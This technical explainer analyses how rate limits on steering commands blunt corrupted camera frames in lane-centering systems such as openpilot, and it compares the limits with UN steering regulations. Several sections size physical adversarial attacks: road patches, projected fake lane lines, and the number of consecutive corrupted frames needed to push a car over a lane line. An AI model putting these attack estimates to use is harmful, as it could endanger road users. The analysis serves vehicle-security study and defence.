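# Rate limits on steering and braking commands as a defence against corrupted perception in autonomous vehicles

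## How a car turns camera frames into steering and braking

A rate limit caps how much a steering or braking command may change from one control cycle to the next. A control cycle is one pass of the loop that sends these commands, and it often lasts 10 milliseconds. Engineers use rate limits to protect the steering mechanism, keep the ride stable and comfortable, and give a human driver time to take over when the automation makes a mistake.

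The rate limits also matter for security. A car that steers by camera uses software to locate the lane in each image, and that software can make mistakes if a sensor glitches or somebody has tampered with the road. With a rate limit, one bad image can barely move the car, so an attacker who wants to push it out of its lane has to corrupt many images in a row. The number depends largely on how often the car takes in a new image and how often it issues a command.

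### One frame through a lane-centering system

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. It is Level 2 automation, so the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo all sell versions of it. The easiest one to study is openpilot, an open-source system from the company comma, which owners add to an ordinary car by mounting a dashcam-like device. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) analyses version 0.7.0, released in December 2019, in order to attack it, and describes how it works in unusual detail.

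A frame is one camera image, or one sweep of another sensor. In that version of openpilot, the lane detector processed a frame every 50 milliseconds (20 Hz). Its neural network received an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high, along with 512 numbers it had computed while processing the previous frame. Lane lines hardly change shape in 50 milliseconds, so reusing these numbers steadies the result.

The network produced three curves: the left lane line, the right lane line, and a predicted driving path. Each curve had 192 points, one for every metre ahead of the car, with an uncertainty for each point and one confidence score for the whole line. That makes 1,155 numbers per frame. openpilot then fitted a cubic polynomial to each curve and averaged the curves, weighted by confidence, to get the desired path. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*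 (2021) explains that the average relies more on the predicted path when confidence in the lane lines is low, and otherwise stays closer to the middle of the two lines.

A corrupted frame is one whose content makes perception report something false. If the network reports lane lines that bend left on a straight road, the desired path also bends left, and the later stages compute commands that accurately follow this wrong path.

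The next stage used model predictive control to turn the path into a steering decision. This method uses a simplified model of the car's motion to find the steering that would best follow the path over the next stretch of road, and repeats the calculation whenever new information arrives. openpilot's controller took the desired path, current speed and current steering angle, and produced one desired steering angle every 50 milliseconds, the same rate as the lane detector.

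Openpilot updated its steering command at 100 Hz, or five times for every camera frame. Each update moved the command from its previous value closer to the desired angle, and openpilot sent the result over the CAN bus, the shared wiring on which a car's computers exchange messages. When Sato and colleagues connected openpilot to a driving simulator that could not keep up in real time, they preserved this ratio by running five control iterations per frame and applying each for 0.01 seconds of simulated time.

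A corrupted frame could therefore affect five steering commands before output from the next frame replaced it, and openpilot let the angle change by at most 0.25 degrees per command. Processing delay makes this effect start later but does not prolong it, provided the next frame arrives on schedule.

Other lane-centering systems command a torque, whereas openpilot commanded an angle. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), prepared for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, analyses a generic design of this kind. Its control module compares the car's position and heading with a reference path, calculates the sideways correction, and converts that into a torque request. The steering system weighs the request against the driver's effort at the steering wheel and requests from other systems, such as stability control, before turning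 the road wheels. In most current cars, the electric power steering unit does this, using a motor and computer with their own command limits.

Braking follows a process parallel to steering. The perception system detects the lane and any vehicle ahead, a planner sets a target speed, and a controller converts the difference between target and actual speed into throttle and brake commands. A corrupted frame can make the perception system detect an obstacle that isn't there or miss one that is. The two processes also overlap because a car can brake the wheels on one side harder than those on the other to help it turn, as Becker and colleagues note.

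### Other clocks

The pairing of 20 Hz and 100 Hz is typical but not universal. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) describes a system whose cameras deliver 30 frames a second and whose laser scanner delivers 10 sweeps a second. It plans at 10 Hz and sends the vehicle a command every 10 milliseconds, so each plan governs ten commands. On the real-world drives in *Lab2Car* (2024), which used software from the company Motional, perception ran at 20 Hz and planning at 10 Hz, so two perception results arrived for every plan. The camera's frame rate alone therefore doesn't determine how long one corrupted frame can influence the steering, because the last output of a slower downstream stage stays in effect until that stage runs again.

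Some designs update commands between camera frames. *Beyond Planning* (2026) pairs perception, which takes about 16 milliseconds per cycle, with a fast control path that takes less than half a millisecond. In closed-loop tests at reduced perception rates, the fast path maintained driving quality. With the same network, driving quality collapsed when perception ran at 5 Hz and the command stayed frozen between frames. A fast path like this corrects for the car's own motion but receives no new information about the lane between frames, so it would presumably follow a false lane as smoothly as a real one.

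openpilot itself has moved on. According to comma's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, its 2026 version, a learned driving policy has taken over from the older chain, lane lines serve only for display, and the hand-coded predictive controllers went in 2025. Anyone reading the 2020 description as a map of today's openpilot will go wrong in the middle of it. The end of the chain is more durable. The current display still has an arc that shows the driver how close the car is to its lateral actuation limits, and a cap placed there works the same way whatever produced the command.

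### Rate, magnitude and jerk

Write $r_k$ for the command that the controller requests in control cycle $k$, and $u_k$ for the command that actually goes out. A rate limit $\Delta$ requires

$$|u_k - u_{k-1}| \le \Delta,$$

and the usual way to enforce it is a clamp on the step:

$$u_k = u_{k-1} + \max\{-\Delta,\ \min\{\Delta,\ r_k - u_{k-1}\}\}.$$

If the request lies within $\Delta$ of the last command, the clamp leaves it unchanged. If it lies further away, the command moves towards it by exactly $\Delta$. Requests for 10 degrees and 90 degrees therefore produce the same first movement, which limits the effect of a corrupted frame. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) models the steering hardware with a continuous version of the clamp, in which the steering angle moves towards its command at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, up to a maximum steering velocity.

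A magnitude limit $U$ caps the size of the command, $|u_k| \le U$, however slowly the command changes. Neither limit can replace the other, because an attacker could gradually turn the steering to any angle the mechanism allows if there were only a rate limit, and a single frame could send the command straight to $U$ if there were only a magnitude limit.

Controllers in the research literature commonly carry both. *A Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with an Uncertainty Propagation Horizon* (2023) limits the front wheels to 0.61 radians either way, about 35 degrees, and their turning speed to 0.322 radians per second. At that speed the wheels need nearly two seconds to go from straight ahead to the magnitude limit, and in one 10-millisecond cycle they turn by less than a fifth of a degree. *Planning and Tracking Control of Full Drive-by-Wire Electric Vehicles in Unstructured Scenario*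 (2023) allows 25 degrees either way and a change of 0.47 degrees per step. (These are angles at the road wheels. The steering wheel turns through many more degrees for the same effect, so a figure means little until one knows where along the mechanism it applies.)

Magnitude limits apply to braking too. The 2023 stochastic controller allows a deceleration of up to 4.5 m/s² at speeds up to 11 m/s, and up to 3.5 m/s² above that. It also limits braking and cornering together. Each acceleration is divided by its own maximum and squared, and the two results may not add up to more than one, so the car cannot turn while braking at its limit.

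The jerk limit applies to the car's motion, while the other two limits apply to the command. Lateral jerk is how fast the car's sideways, or lateral, acceleration changes. *TAM 212*, a dynamics course at the University of Illinois, illustrates jerk with a car that drives from a straight directly into a semicircle. The car's lateral acceleration jumps instantly from zero on the straight to $v^2/\rho$ on the curve, where $v$ is the car's speed and $\rho$ is the curve's radius.

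For small steering angles, and leaving tyre slip aside, $1/\rho$ is roughly the front-wheel angle $\delta$ divided by the wheelbase $L$. At constant speed this gives

$$a_{\text{lat}} \approx \frac{v^2}{L}\,\delta, \qquad j_{\text{lat}} \approx \frac{v^2}{L}\,\dot{\delta}.$$

At a given steering rate, jerk grows with the square of speed, so a fixed limit on steering rate that is harmless in a car park permits four times as much jerk at 100 km/h as at 50. A jerk limit avoids this by tightening the permitted steering rate as the car goes faster, but it needs a trustworthy speed reading. If the reading is too low, the limit will be too loose.

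### Where the limits sit, and why engineers put them there

A limit can be built into the planner as a constraint on the optimisation, which keeps the planned path to one the car can drive. openpilot's predictive controller had a maximum steering angle of this kind, and the 2023 controllers build in both their caps this way. A limit can also be placed in the controller, between the steering decision and the outgoing message, where Sato and colleagues found openpilot's 0.25-degree limit. A separate safety processor can then check every message on its way to the car. comma has one, and emphasises in its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that openpilot's functional safety does not depend on the neural network or anything else running on the main device. Finally, the steering unit has the manufacturer's own limits. If a car has several of these limits, the tightest one applies.

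All four places come after perception, so a falsely detected lane cannot disable a cap at any of them. The choice of place therefore matters little against corrupted frames alone, but it matters a great deal if the main computer has a bug or an intruder. In that case, a cap in the planner guarantees nothing, while the one in the steering unit still holds. Corrupted perception and a faulty or compromised computer are different threats, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

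The reasons for the limits are mostly mundane. Sato and colleagues cite the physical constraints of the mechanical control units, along with driving stability and safety. A steering motor has a top speed, so commanding a faster turn achieves nothing. Stability matters most near the limit of tyre grip. The controller in *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) is designed for that situation, and it still has limits on the magnitude and rate of steering, as well as a constraint that keeps the rear tyres from saturating. Sometimes the only stated reason is the driver's comfort, as in *Robust Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles/Self Driving Cars* (2018), which limits the steering rate to 0.5 radians per second.

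Limits on commands also protect the driver's ability to step in. A main requirement in comma's documentation page *Safety* is that the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. Becker and colleagues describe a related limit on the magnitude of torque, for example 3 newton-metres in either direction, which is low enough for a driver to overpower the system by hand. They also note that a system with so little torque may be unable to follow tighter curves.

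None of these reasons involves an attacker. Becker and colleagues analyse only malfunctioning electronics, not perception failures. Sato and colleagues encountered the rate limit as an obstacle to their own attack. Engineers chose the limits with motors, tyres and drivers in mind, so any security the limits provide is a side effect.

### How a frame becomes corrupted

Persistence is the number of consecutive frames an attack must corrupt to succeed. Whether a rate limit helps therefore depends on how long a given kind of corruption tends to last.

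A momentary sensor fault can be over within one frame. Becker and colleagues give the example of an intermittent connection between the lane sensors and the control module, which can leave the module with a wrong reference path or a wrong estimate of the car's position in the lane. A rate limit works best against this kind of fault while it stays momentary, but a loose connector may cut out repeatedly.

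In a spoofing attack, an attacker transmits a signal that a sensor registers as genuine. Sato and colleagues list earlier work on spoofing or jamming cameras, laser scanners, radar, ultrasonic sensors and inertial sensors. The attack lasts as long as the attacker can keep the signal on target, and a car at highway speed travels almost 1.5 metres per frame at 20 Hz.

Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack in which researchers misled a Tesla Model S at night with fake lane lines projected from a drone. A projector can likewise flash an image for a twentieth of a second, which a driver might well miss, or keep it on. The flash corrupts only a frame or two, which makes its effect easy for a rate limit to contain, so an attacker facing a rate limit has a strong reason to keep projecting the image.

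A pattern printed on the road stays there without further effort from the attacker. Sato and Chen mention small stickers that led a Tesla into the adjacent lane on a stretch of road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues designed patches that looked like dirty road repairs and made them 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, so that each would stay in view for at least a few seconds at high speed. At 29 m/s (65 mph), a car takes about 1.2 seconds to drive over the longest patch. Its camera captures about 25 frames in that time, in addition to those it captures on the approach.

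## How a rate limit works and how far one bad frame can move the car

In code, the clamp takes only a few lines:

```
change   = requested - previous
change   = min(max(change, -limit), +limit)
command  = previous + change
previous = command
```

Suppose the steering wheel is straight, the limit is 0.25 degrees per command, and the controller requests 90 degrees. The first command is 0.25 degrees, the next is 0.5, then 0.75, and so on for as long as the request lasts. If the request drops back to zero, the commands come down in the same steps.

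The last line is easy to get wrong. It has to store the command that was sent, not the one the controller requested. If it stored the request, the next cycle would compare 90 degrees with 90 degrees, find no change to limit, and send the full 90, so the limit would only delay a bad command by 10 milliseconds. MathWorks' *Rate Limiter*, a standard block in the Simulink simulation software, avoids this by comparing each new input with its own previous output.

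That block also divides the change by the time since the last step, so a late cycle allows a larger change. After a stall of 50 milliseconds, a limit of 25 degrees per second allows a single jump of 1.25 degrees, while a limit of 0.25 degrees per cycle still allows only 0.25 degrees. The two limits are equivalent when every cycle is on time.

The stored steering command should start from the steering wheel's actual angle, because a driver may switch the system on in the middle of a bend. Neither mode of the MathWorks block does this. In continuous mode, the first output equals the first input, so the first command is not limited. In discrete mode, the block starts from a preset value, which is zero by default.

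### One corrupted frame at 45 mph

Sato and colleagues calculated how far a single corrupted frame can move a car under openpilot's steering limit. The limit is 0.25 degrees per command, so the frame's five commands can turn the steering wheel by at most 1.25 degrees, even if the controller calculates a turn of 90 degrees. The researchers report that this moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. They don't show how they calculated the sideways movement, but the figure can be checked.

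The check needs a model of how a car responds to steering. The kinematic bicycle model treats each pair of wheels, front and rear, as a single wheel and assumes that neither slips sideways. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) uses a version whose input is the steering rate, the quantity that a rate limit bounds. The car model in LaValle's *A continuous-steering car* can include the same kind of bound.

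Let $y$ be the sideways position of the rear axle, $\psi$ the car's heading relative to the lane, $\delta$ the angle of the front wheels and $\omega$ the rate at which they turn. With speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$,

$$\dot y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta, \qquad \dot\delta = \omega.$$

For small angles the sine and tangent drop out, and the three equations combine into the formula for lateral jerk:

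$$\dddot y = \frac{v^2\,\omega}{L} = j.$$

So a car whose steering turns at a constant rate has constant lateral jerk $j$.

Sato and colleagues modelled a 2017 Toyota RAV4. Its wheelbase is 2.65 metres and its steering ratio is 16.88, so the steering wheel turns 16.88 degrees for each degree the front wheels turn. The limit of 0.25 degrees per cycle allows the steering wheel to turn at up to 25 degrees per second, which turns the front wheels at 1.48 degrees (0.0258 radians) per second. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), this produces a lateral jerk of about 3.9 m/s³.

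If the car starts out straight, integrating the lateral jerk $j$ three times over one frame of length $T = 0.05$ seconds gives a deviation of $jT^3/6$, or 0.08 millimetres. The published figure of 0.3 millimetres is well above this, probably because it assumes that the full 1.25 degrees applies from the start of the frame instead of building up, which would give 0.25 millimetres. The deviation also depends on where it is measured, because the front of the car swings out further than the back. The midpoint between the axles moves 0.4 millimetres and the front axle 0.7. The published figure has the right order of magnitude.

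The check also shows that the 0.25 degrees refers to the steering wheel, because if it referred to the front wheels, even the rear axle would move 1.4 millimetres.

Sato and colleagues attribute the 0.25-degree limit to Tinkla, a project for Teslas, but their driving data comes from a Toyota, so the calculation may describe a combination of parts that no car on the road has. Another car's wheelbase and steering ratio would change the deviation in proportion, but not by enough to make a fraction of a millimetre dangerous.

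### After the next frame arrives

The 0.3 millimetres covers only the 50 milliseconds before the next frame. When that frame arrives, the steering wheel is still 1.25 degrees off centre and the car is still turning.

Suppose the next frame is clean and the controller asks for straight ahead. The rate limit applies to the return as well, so the steering wheel needs another five commands to get back. Over the whole 100 milliseconds the steering angle rises and falls in a triangle, and the car's heading changes by

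$$\psi = \frac{v\,\omega\,T^2}{L} = \frac{jT^2}{v} \approx 0.0005 \text{ radians},$$

or about 0.03 degrees. The car has moved half a millimetre by then. Its wheels are straight again, but it is pointing very slightly the wrong way, and at 20.1 m/s this makes it drift sideways at about 1 centimetre per second.

If nothing corrected the drift, a car in the middle of a highway lane would take more than a minute to reach the lane line. A working lane-centering system would correct it much sooner, because the error is visible in every clean frame. The peak deviation would be about 1 millimetre with the fastest correction the limit allows, and several millimetres with a gentle correction that takes a second. When Sato and colleagues ran openpilot in a simulator with no attack, its maximum deviation averaged up to 1.8 centimetres, so the effect of one corrupted frame would be hard to distinguish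 from the car's normal wandering.

All this assumes that the corrupted frame affects only its own 50 milliseconds. The effect can last longer if the perception system carries information from one frame to the next. It can also last longer if the camera stops delivering frames, because the commands keep moving towards the last bad request until something replaces it.

### The same frame without the cap

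Sato and colleagues say that without a rate limit, a single-frame attack could be highly effective because the car could turn its steering to something like 90 degrees within that frame. This claim looks too strong, because turning a steering wheel 90 degrees in a 50-millisecond frame takes 1,800 degrees per second, which is faster than steering motors can manage. An answer in Bitbucket's *Steering Velocity Restriction Question*, a support thread about a drive-by-wire kit, gives the system's maximum command as 500 degrees per second. Polack and colleagues' planner limits the front wheels to 0.5 radians per second, which is about 480 degrees per second at the steering wheel with the RAV4's steering ratio.

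At 500 degrees per second, one frame turns the steering wheel by 25 degrees, twenty times as far as openpilot's limit allows. The results calculated above scale by the same factor. The rear axle moves 1.6 millimetres during the frame, and the car drifts at 20 centimetres per second once the wheels are straight again. Without correction, it would reach the lane line in under four seconds. With the fastest possible correction, it would stray about 2 centimetres.

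Tyre grip also limits how far a steering command can move the car. In an example from *Vehicle steering*, part of the documentation for the control-engineering library python-control, a front-wheel angle of 0.05 radians (3 degrees) at 30 m/s corresponds to a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s², or 1.5 times gravity. The RAV4 at 45 mph with its steering wheel at 90 degrees would need about 14 m/s². Tyres can hold roughly 1 g on a dry road, so they would slide before the car reached either figure.

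That bound holds however fast the steering motor is. At a sideways acceleration of 1 g, a car moves only 1.2 centimetres sideways in 50 milliseconds. But by then it would be moving sideways at half a metre per second and might be skidding. The bicycle model is not useful for predicting how a skidding car recovers.

When one corrupted frame is followed by clean ones, the cap reduces the disturbance from centimetres to about a millimetre. Without the cap, the car would probably still stay in its lane, unless it lost grip or corrected itself badly. The cap helps more against a long run of corrupted frames.

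### Many frames in a row

If the corruption continues, the steering wheel keeps turning. The steering angle grows in proportion to time, the heading in proportion to time squared, and the lateral deviation in proportion to time cubed:

$$y(t) = \frac{j\,t^3}{6}.$$

An attack that lasts twice as long moves the car eight times as far.

*Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) calculates the last moment at which a driver can still steer around a car ahead. The modelled driver turns the steering at a constant maximum rate until it reaches a maximum angle, then holds it there. An attacker trying to move a car out of its lane as fast as possible under a rate limit would steer the same way. The simplest of the paper's four vehicle models is a point mass, which ignores the car's rotation. Under constant jerk, a point mass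 follows the cubic law above.

The following figures are for the RAV4 on a straight road at constant speed, with the steering starting from centre and turning at the rate limit throughout. The deviation is that of the rear axle when the last corrupted frame ends.

| Corrupted frames | Time | Steering wheel angle | Lateral acceleration at 45 mph | Lateral deviation at 45 mph | Lateral deviation at 65 mph |
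|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.25° | 0.2 m/s² | 0.08 mm | 0.17 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 6.25° | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 cm | 2.1 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 12.5° | 2.0 m/s² | 8.2 cm | 17 cm |
| 20 | 1.0 s | 25° | 3.9 m/s² | 66 cm | 1.4 m |
| 30 | 1.5 s | 37.5° | 5.9 m/s² | 2.2 m | 4.6 m |

The car's sideways deviation grows with the square of its speed, because a faster car changes heading more quickly for a given steering angle and also moves sideways more quickly for a given heading. Going from 45 to 65 mph multiplies each deviation by 2.1. At 20 mph, twenty corrupted frames would move the car only 13 centimetres. Regulations on automated steering tend to limit lateral jerk instead of the steering rate.

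The figures at the bottom of the table should be treated with some caution. Polack and colleagues found that the kinematic bicycle model holds while lateral acceleration stays below half of what the tyres can provide. On a dry road that threshold is about 4.9 m/s², which the RAV4 would reach during the 25th frame at 45 mph and during the 12th at 65 mph. On a wet road with half the grip, the threshold falls to about 2.5 m/s², and the car would reach it during the 13th frame at 45 mph. The entry for 30 frames at 65 mph is physically impossible because it would take 12 m/s², and the tyres can provide only about 9.8 m/s² on a dry road.

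More detailed models are also valid only within certain ranges. The dynamic bicycle model, a common step up, lets the tyres slip sideways in proportion to the force on them. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one source that puts its limit at 0.4 g and another that puts it at 0.2 g. At 45 mph, the RAV4 passes 0.2 g after ten frames and 0.4 g after twenty. Kovaceva and colleagues likewise found that their three simpler models, including the kinematic one, are inaccurate under some conditions in predicting how long a steering manoeuvre takes.

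For an ordinary car, most of these errors make the model overestimate how far a bad frame moves it, so the table is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. As the tyres begin to slip, the car turns less sharply than the kinematic model predicts, and both the steering and the body take time to respond.

It is also a worst case because it assumes that the controller's target steering angle always exceeds the current angle. Sato and colleagues printed one of their road patches at miniature scale and showed it to openpilot's camera, and in most lighting the target was about 24.5 degrees to the left. The ramp would reach that angle in the 20th frame. The steering angle would then stay constant, and the deviation would grow roughly with the square of time instead of the cube.

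The attack also has to keep working as the car turns. At 45 mph, the car points 1.4 degrees away from the lane after ten frames and 5.6 degrees after twenty, so the camera sees the road from a different position and angle in each frame. Sato and colleagues treat this as one of the main difficulties of their attack and trace it to the rate limit. To handle it, they used a kinematic bicycle model to predict the car's position at each frame, then altered recorded images to match.

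These results don't apply directly to cars that take torque commands. In those cars, a rate limit caps how fast the torque changes, and the resulting steering angle depends on the tyres and the speed.

### Why the frames have to be consecutive

Clean frames between the corrupted ones greatly reduce how far the car drifts, because each one lets the steering wheel turn back towards centre. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph receives ten corrupted frames and ten clean ones over one second, and the controller only straightens the wheels on clean frames. If all the corrupted frames come first, the steering wheel turns to 12.5 degrees and then back, and the car ends the second 49 centimetres off its path. If corrupted and clean frames alternate, the steering wheel never turns more than 1.25 degrees, and the car ends up 4.9 centimetres off.

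In general, $N$ consecutive corrupted frames do $N$ times as much damage by this measure as $N$ corrupted frames that alternate with clean ones. The difference would be larger with a real controller, which would also use the clean frames to steer back towards the middle of the lane. A flickering sensor fault is therefore much less dangerous than a pattern that stays in view, even when both corrupt the same number of frames.

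### The smallest number of frames that is enough

Setting the cubic law equal to a target deviation $D$ gives the minimum persistence:

$$N_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{6D}{j}\right)^{1/3} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{6DL}{v^2\omega}\right)^{1/3} \right\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole frame. Sato and Chen put the distance to the lane line at 0.735 metres for a car centred in a 3.6-metre highway lane. At 45 mph, the formula gives 21 frames, or a little over a second, for the car to reach the line. The front axle swings out first and reaches it in 19 frames.

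But this counts only the deviation that builds up while the attack is still running. After ten frames the car is just 8 centimetres off its path, yet it is already moving sideways at half a metre per second with its steering wheel turned 12.5 degrees. The rate limit that slowed the attack now slows the recovery. The best any controller can do is to turn the steering wheel back at the full limit, through the centre and out the other side, until the sideways motion stops. If the attack lasted for a time $t$, stopping the car's sideways motion takes another $(1+\sqrt2)\,t$, and the deviation peaks at

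$$y_{\text{peak}} = \left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt2}{3}\right) j\,t^3 \approx 1.94\,j\,t^3.$$

That is nearly twelve times the deviation at the moment the attack ended. Ten corrupted frames at 45 mph would move the car 96 centimetres, enough to put it over the line. The car would cross the line about 1.3 seconds after the first corrupted frame, three quarters of a second after the camera images returned to normal.

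How long the attack must last therefore depends on whether the car has to reach the line during the attack or can reach it afterwards. The table uses 0.735 metres for highways and the 0.285 metres that Sato and colleagues use for narrower local roads.

| Target deviation | Speed | Frames needed to reach it during the attack | Frames needed to reach it at any time, despite the best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
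| 0.285 m (local road) | 45 mph | 16 | 7 |
| 0.735 m (highway) | 45 mph | 21 | 10 |
| 0.735 m (highway) | 65 mph | 17 | 8 |

The larger numbers seem realistic for an attack that stays in view, since successful attacks in Sato and colleagues' main evaluation took about 0.9 seconds on average, or 18 frames. The smaller numbers are the right ones for estimating how brief a successful attack could be. They assume that the driver does nothing, but they also assume that the controller reacts at once and as hard as the limit allows. A gentler controller would let the car drift further.

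A limiter can make recovery easier by letting the steering return to centre faster than it leaves. The MathWorks block has separate settings for rising and falling signals, though a steering limiter would have to choose between them based on which side of centre the wheel is on. If the steering can return twice as fast as it leaves, the peak deviation after an attack of a given length falls by about 43 percent. In a bend, however, the dangerous direction may be back towards centre, in which case the looser limit helps the attacker.

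Comparing cars by frame count can also be misleading, because the limit fixes a length of time, and the number of frames is that time divided by the frame interval. A 40 Hz camera would double every count in the table without making the attack any harder for someone who has stuck a patch to the road. It would, however, halve how long each corrupted frame lasts.

Because of the cube root in the formula, halving the limit raises the minimum persistence by only 26 percent. Doubling the persistence takes a limit one eighth as large, about 0.03 degrees per cycle, at which a car would struggle to enter an ordinary bend. Without any limit, restricted only by a 500-degree-per-second motor and 1 g of tyre grip, the RAV4 at 45 mph would reach the highway lane line in about 9 frames, compared with 21 under openpilot's limit, which makes the steering twenty times slower.

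## What sets the limits: regulations, driver reaction and evasive steering

Governments that regulate automated steering limit the car's motion rather than the steering command. The usual limits, 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ for lateral jerk, come from United Nations vehicle regulations. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries use these regulations to approve new models for sale. The United States does not use this approval system. An approval covers a car as its manufacturer builds it, so it is little help in judging a device like openpilot that an owner adds later.

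### The limits in force

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane centering under a driver's supervision. Manufacturers declare a maximum lateral acceleration for each speed range, and the car may exceed that value by up to 0.3 m/s² if it stays under the regulation's ceiling. The driver must be able to overpower the system with no more than 50 newtons of force. During an automated lane change, the system may add at most 1 m/s² to the lateral acceleration from the road's curve.

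UN Regulation 171 covers newer driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises. Its 2024 text repeats the figures in Regulation 79. The manufacturer specifies the lateral accelerations up to which the car will keep to its lane, and these values may not exceed 3 m/s². Read literally, this limits what the manufacturer may specify, not the lateral acceleration the car may reach. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for a European exemption, treats it as a limit on the car itself. The jerk limit is clearer because it applies to the jerk the system generates.

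The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. The system has primary control, and the driver takes over on request. The regulation's driving requirements contain neither the 3 m/s² ceiling nor the jerk limit. During a lane change, the system only has to aim to add no more than 1 m/s² to the acceleration from the bend.

| Regulation | Applies to | Lateral acceleration | Lateral jerk |
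|---|---|---|---|
| 79 (lane centering) | Cars and vans | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second |
| 79 (lane centering) | Buses and heavier trucks | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second |
| 171 (driver assistance) | Same vehicle classes | Same figures | Same figure |
| 157 (automated lane keeping) | Cars, vans, buses and trucks | No fixed ceiling in the driving requirements | No limit in the driving requirements |

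ISO 11270, an industry standard for lane-keeping assistance, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The entry *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* in Criticality Metrics, an online catalogue of traffic-safety measures, cites it as another source of an upper bound on jerk. The company comma designs openpilot to this standard and uses the same limits of 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ for lateral jerk.

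### What the half-second average lets through

The average jerk over half a second is the change in lateral acceleration over that time, divided by 0.5. The limit of 5 m/s³ therefore amounts to

$$a(t) - a(t-0.5) \le 2.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

This condition allows a sudden jump. A car on a straight road could go to a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s² at once, stay there for half a second, and then go to 3 m/s². At 65 mph, the RAV4 from the earlier calculations would reach 2.5 m/s² with less than 8 degrees of steering-wheel rotation, which a motor running at 500 degrees per second could produce in about 15 milliseconds.

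The averaged limit restrains a single corrupted frame much less than a cap on each command does. A 50-millisecond spike of 2.5 m/s² moves the car 3 millimetres but leaves it drifting sideways at 12.5 centimetres per second, compared with about 1 centimetre per second under openpilot's limit at 45 mph. The controller could still correct the drift once it received clean frames, so the difference matters more when the corruption continues.

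If jerk stays at 5 m/s³ until lateral acceleration reaches 3 m/s², the car covers the 0.735 metres to a highway lane line in 0.98 seconds, or 20 frames. If the acceleration jumps as far as the limit on average jerk allows, the car takes 0.76 seconds, or 16 frames. An attacker can therefore steer a car out of its lane in about a second without exceeding these limits.

The ceiling applies to the car's total lateral acceleration, so in a bend it restricts steering more in one direction than the other. If a car is going round a left-hand bend at 2 m/s², its acceleration to the left can increase by only 1 m/s² before it reaches the 3 m/s² ceiling, but it can shift by 5 m/s² towards the right before it reaches the ceiling on that side. The ceiling therefore protects less against a false lane that sends the car towards the outside of the bend.

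A jerk limit at least lowers the permitted steering rate as the car goes faster. openpilot's fixed limit lets the RAV4 exceed the UN jerk figure above about 51 mph and reach 8.2 m/s³ at 65 mph.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed wider rules for driver assistance. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road-safety group, criticises them for allowing risky technology. The later version of Regulation 171 from which Tesla sought its exemption still contains the acceleration limit. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists an April 2026 proposal to clarify the original version.

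The larger change is a set of rules for cars that drive themselves, which the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The version that would become UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

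The draft covers cars, vans, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the same approach. Under such rules, a manufacturer would presumably have to justify the steering limits it chose instead of citing a figure that applies to everyone.

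### How tight a limit would have to be for a driver to catch every error

Regulation 171 requires the system's actions to remain controllable for the driver, including after a failure, and to allow for the driver's reaction time. It gives no figure for that time. It lists limits on steering output as one possible strategy, alongside driver monitoring and adjustments to the car's position in the lane.

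The figure matters a great deal because the deviation grows with the cube of time. Suppose corrupted frames turn the car as fast as a jerk limit allows, and the driver does nothing for a time $t$. To keep the deviation below $D$ until then, the limit must satisfy

$$j \le \frac{6D}{t^3}.$$

With $D = 0.735$ metres and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, this gives 0.28 m/s³, about one eighteenth of the UN limit. With a reaction time of 1 second, it gives 4.4 m/s³, close to the UN limit.

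| Driver's reaction time | Deviation at 5 m/s³ and 3 m/s² | Jerk limit that keeps the deviation to 0.735 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.78 m | 4.4 m/s³ |
| 1.5 s | 2.2 m | 1.3 m/s³ |
| 2.0 s | 4.4 m | 0.55 m/s³ |
| 2.5 s | 7.3 m | 0.28 m/s³ |

After 2.5 seconds at the UN limits, the car is two highway lanes away from where it should be.

The limits in the last column are slightly too high, because the car is still moving sideways when the driver reacts. After 2.5 seconds at 0.28 m/s³, its sideways speed is almost 0.9 metres per second. Even if the driver could immediately steer back at 3 m/s², the jerk limit would have to be 0.24 m/s³ to keep the car inside the line.

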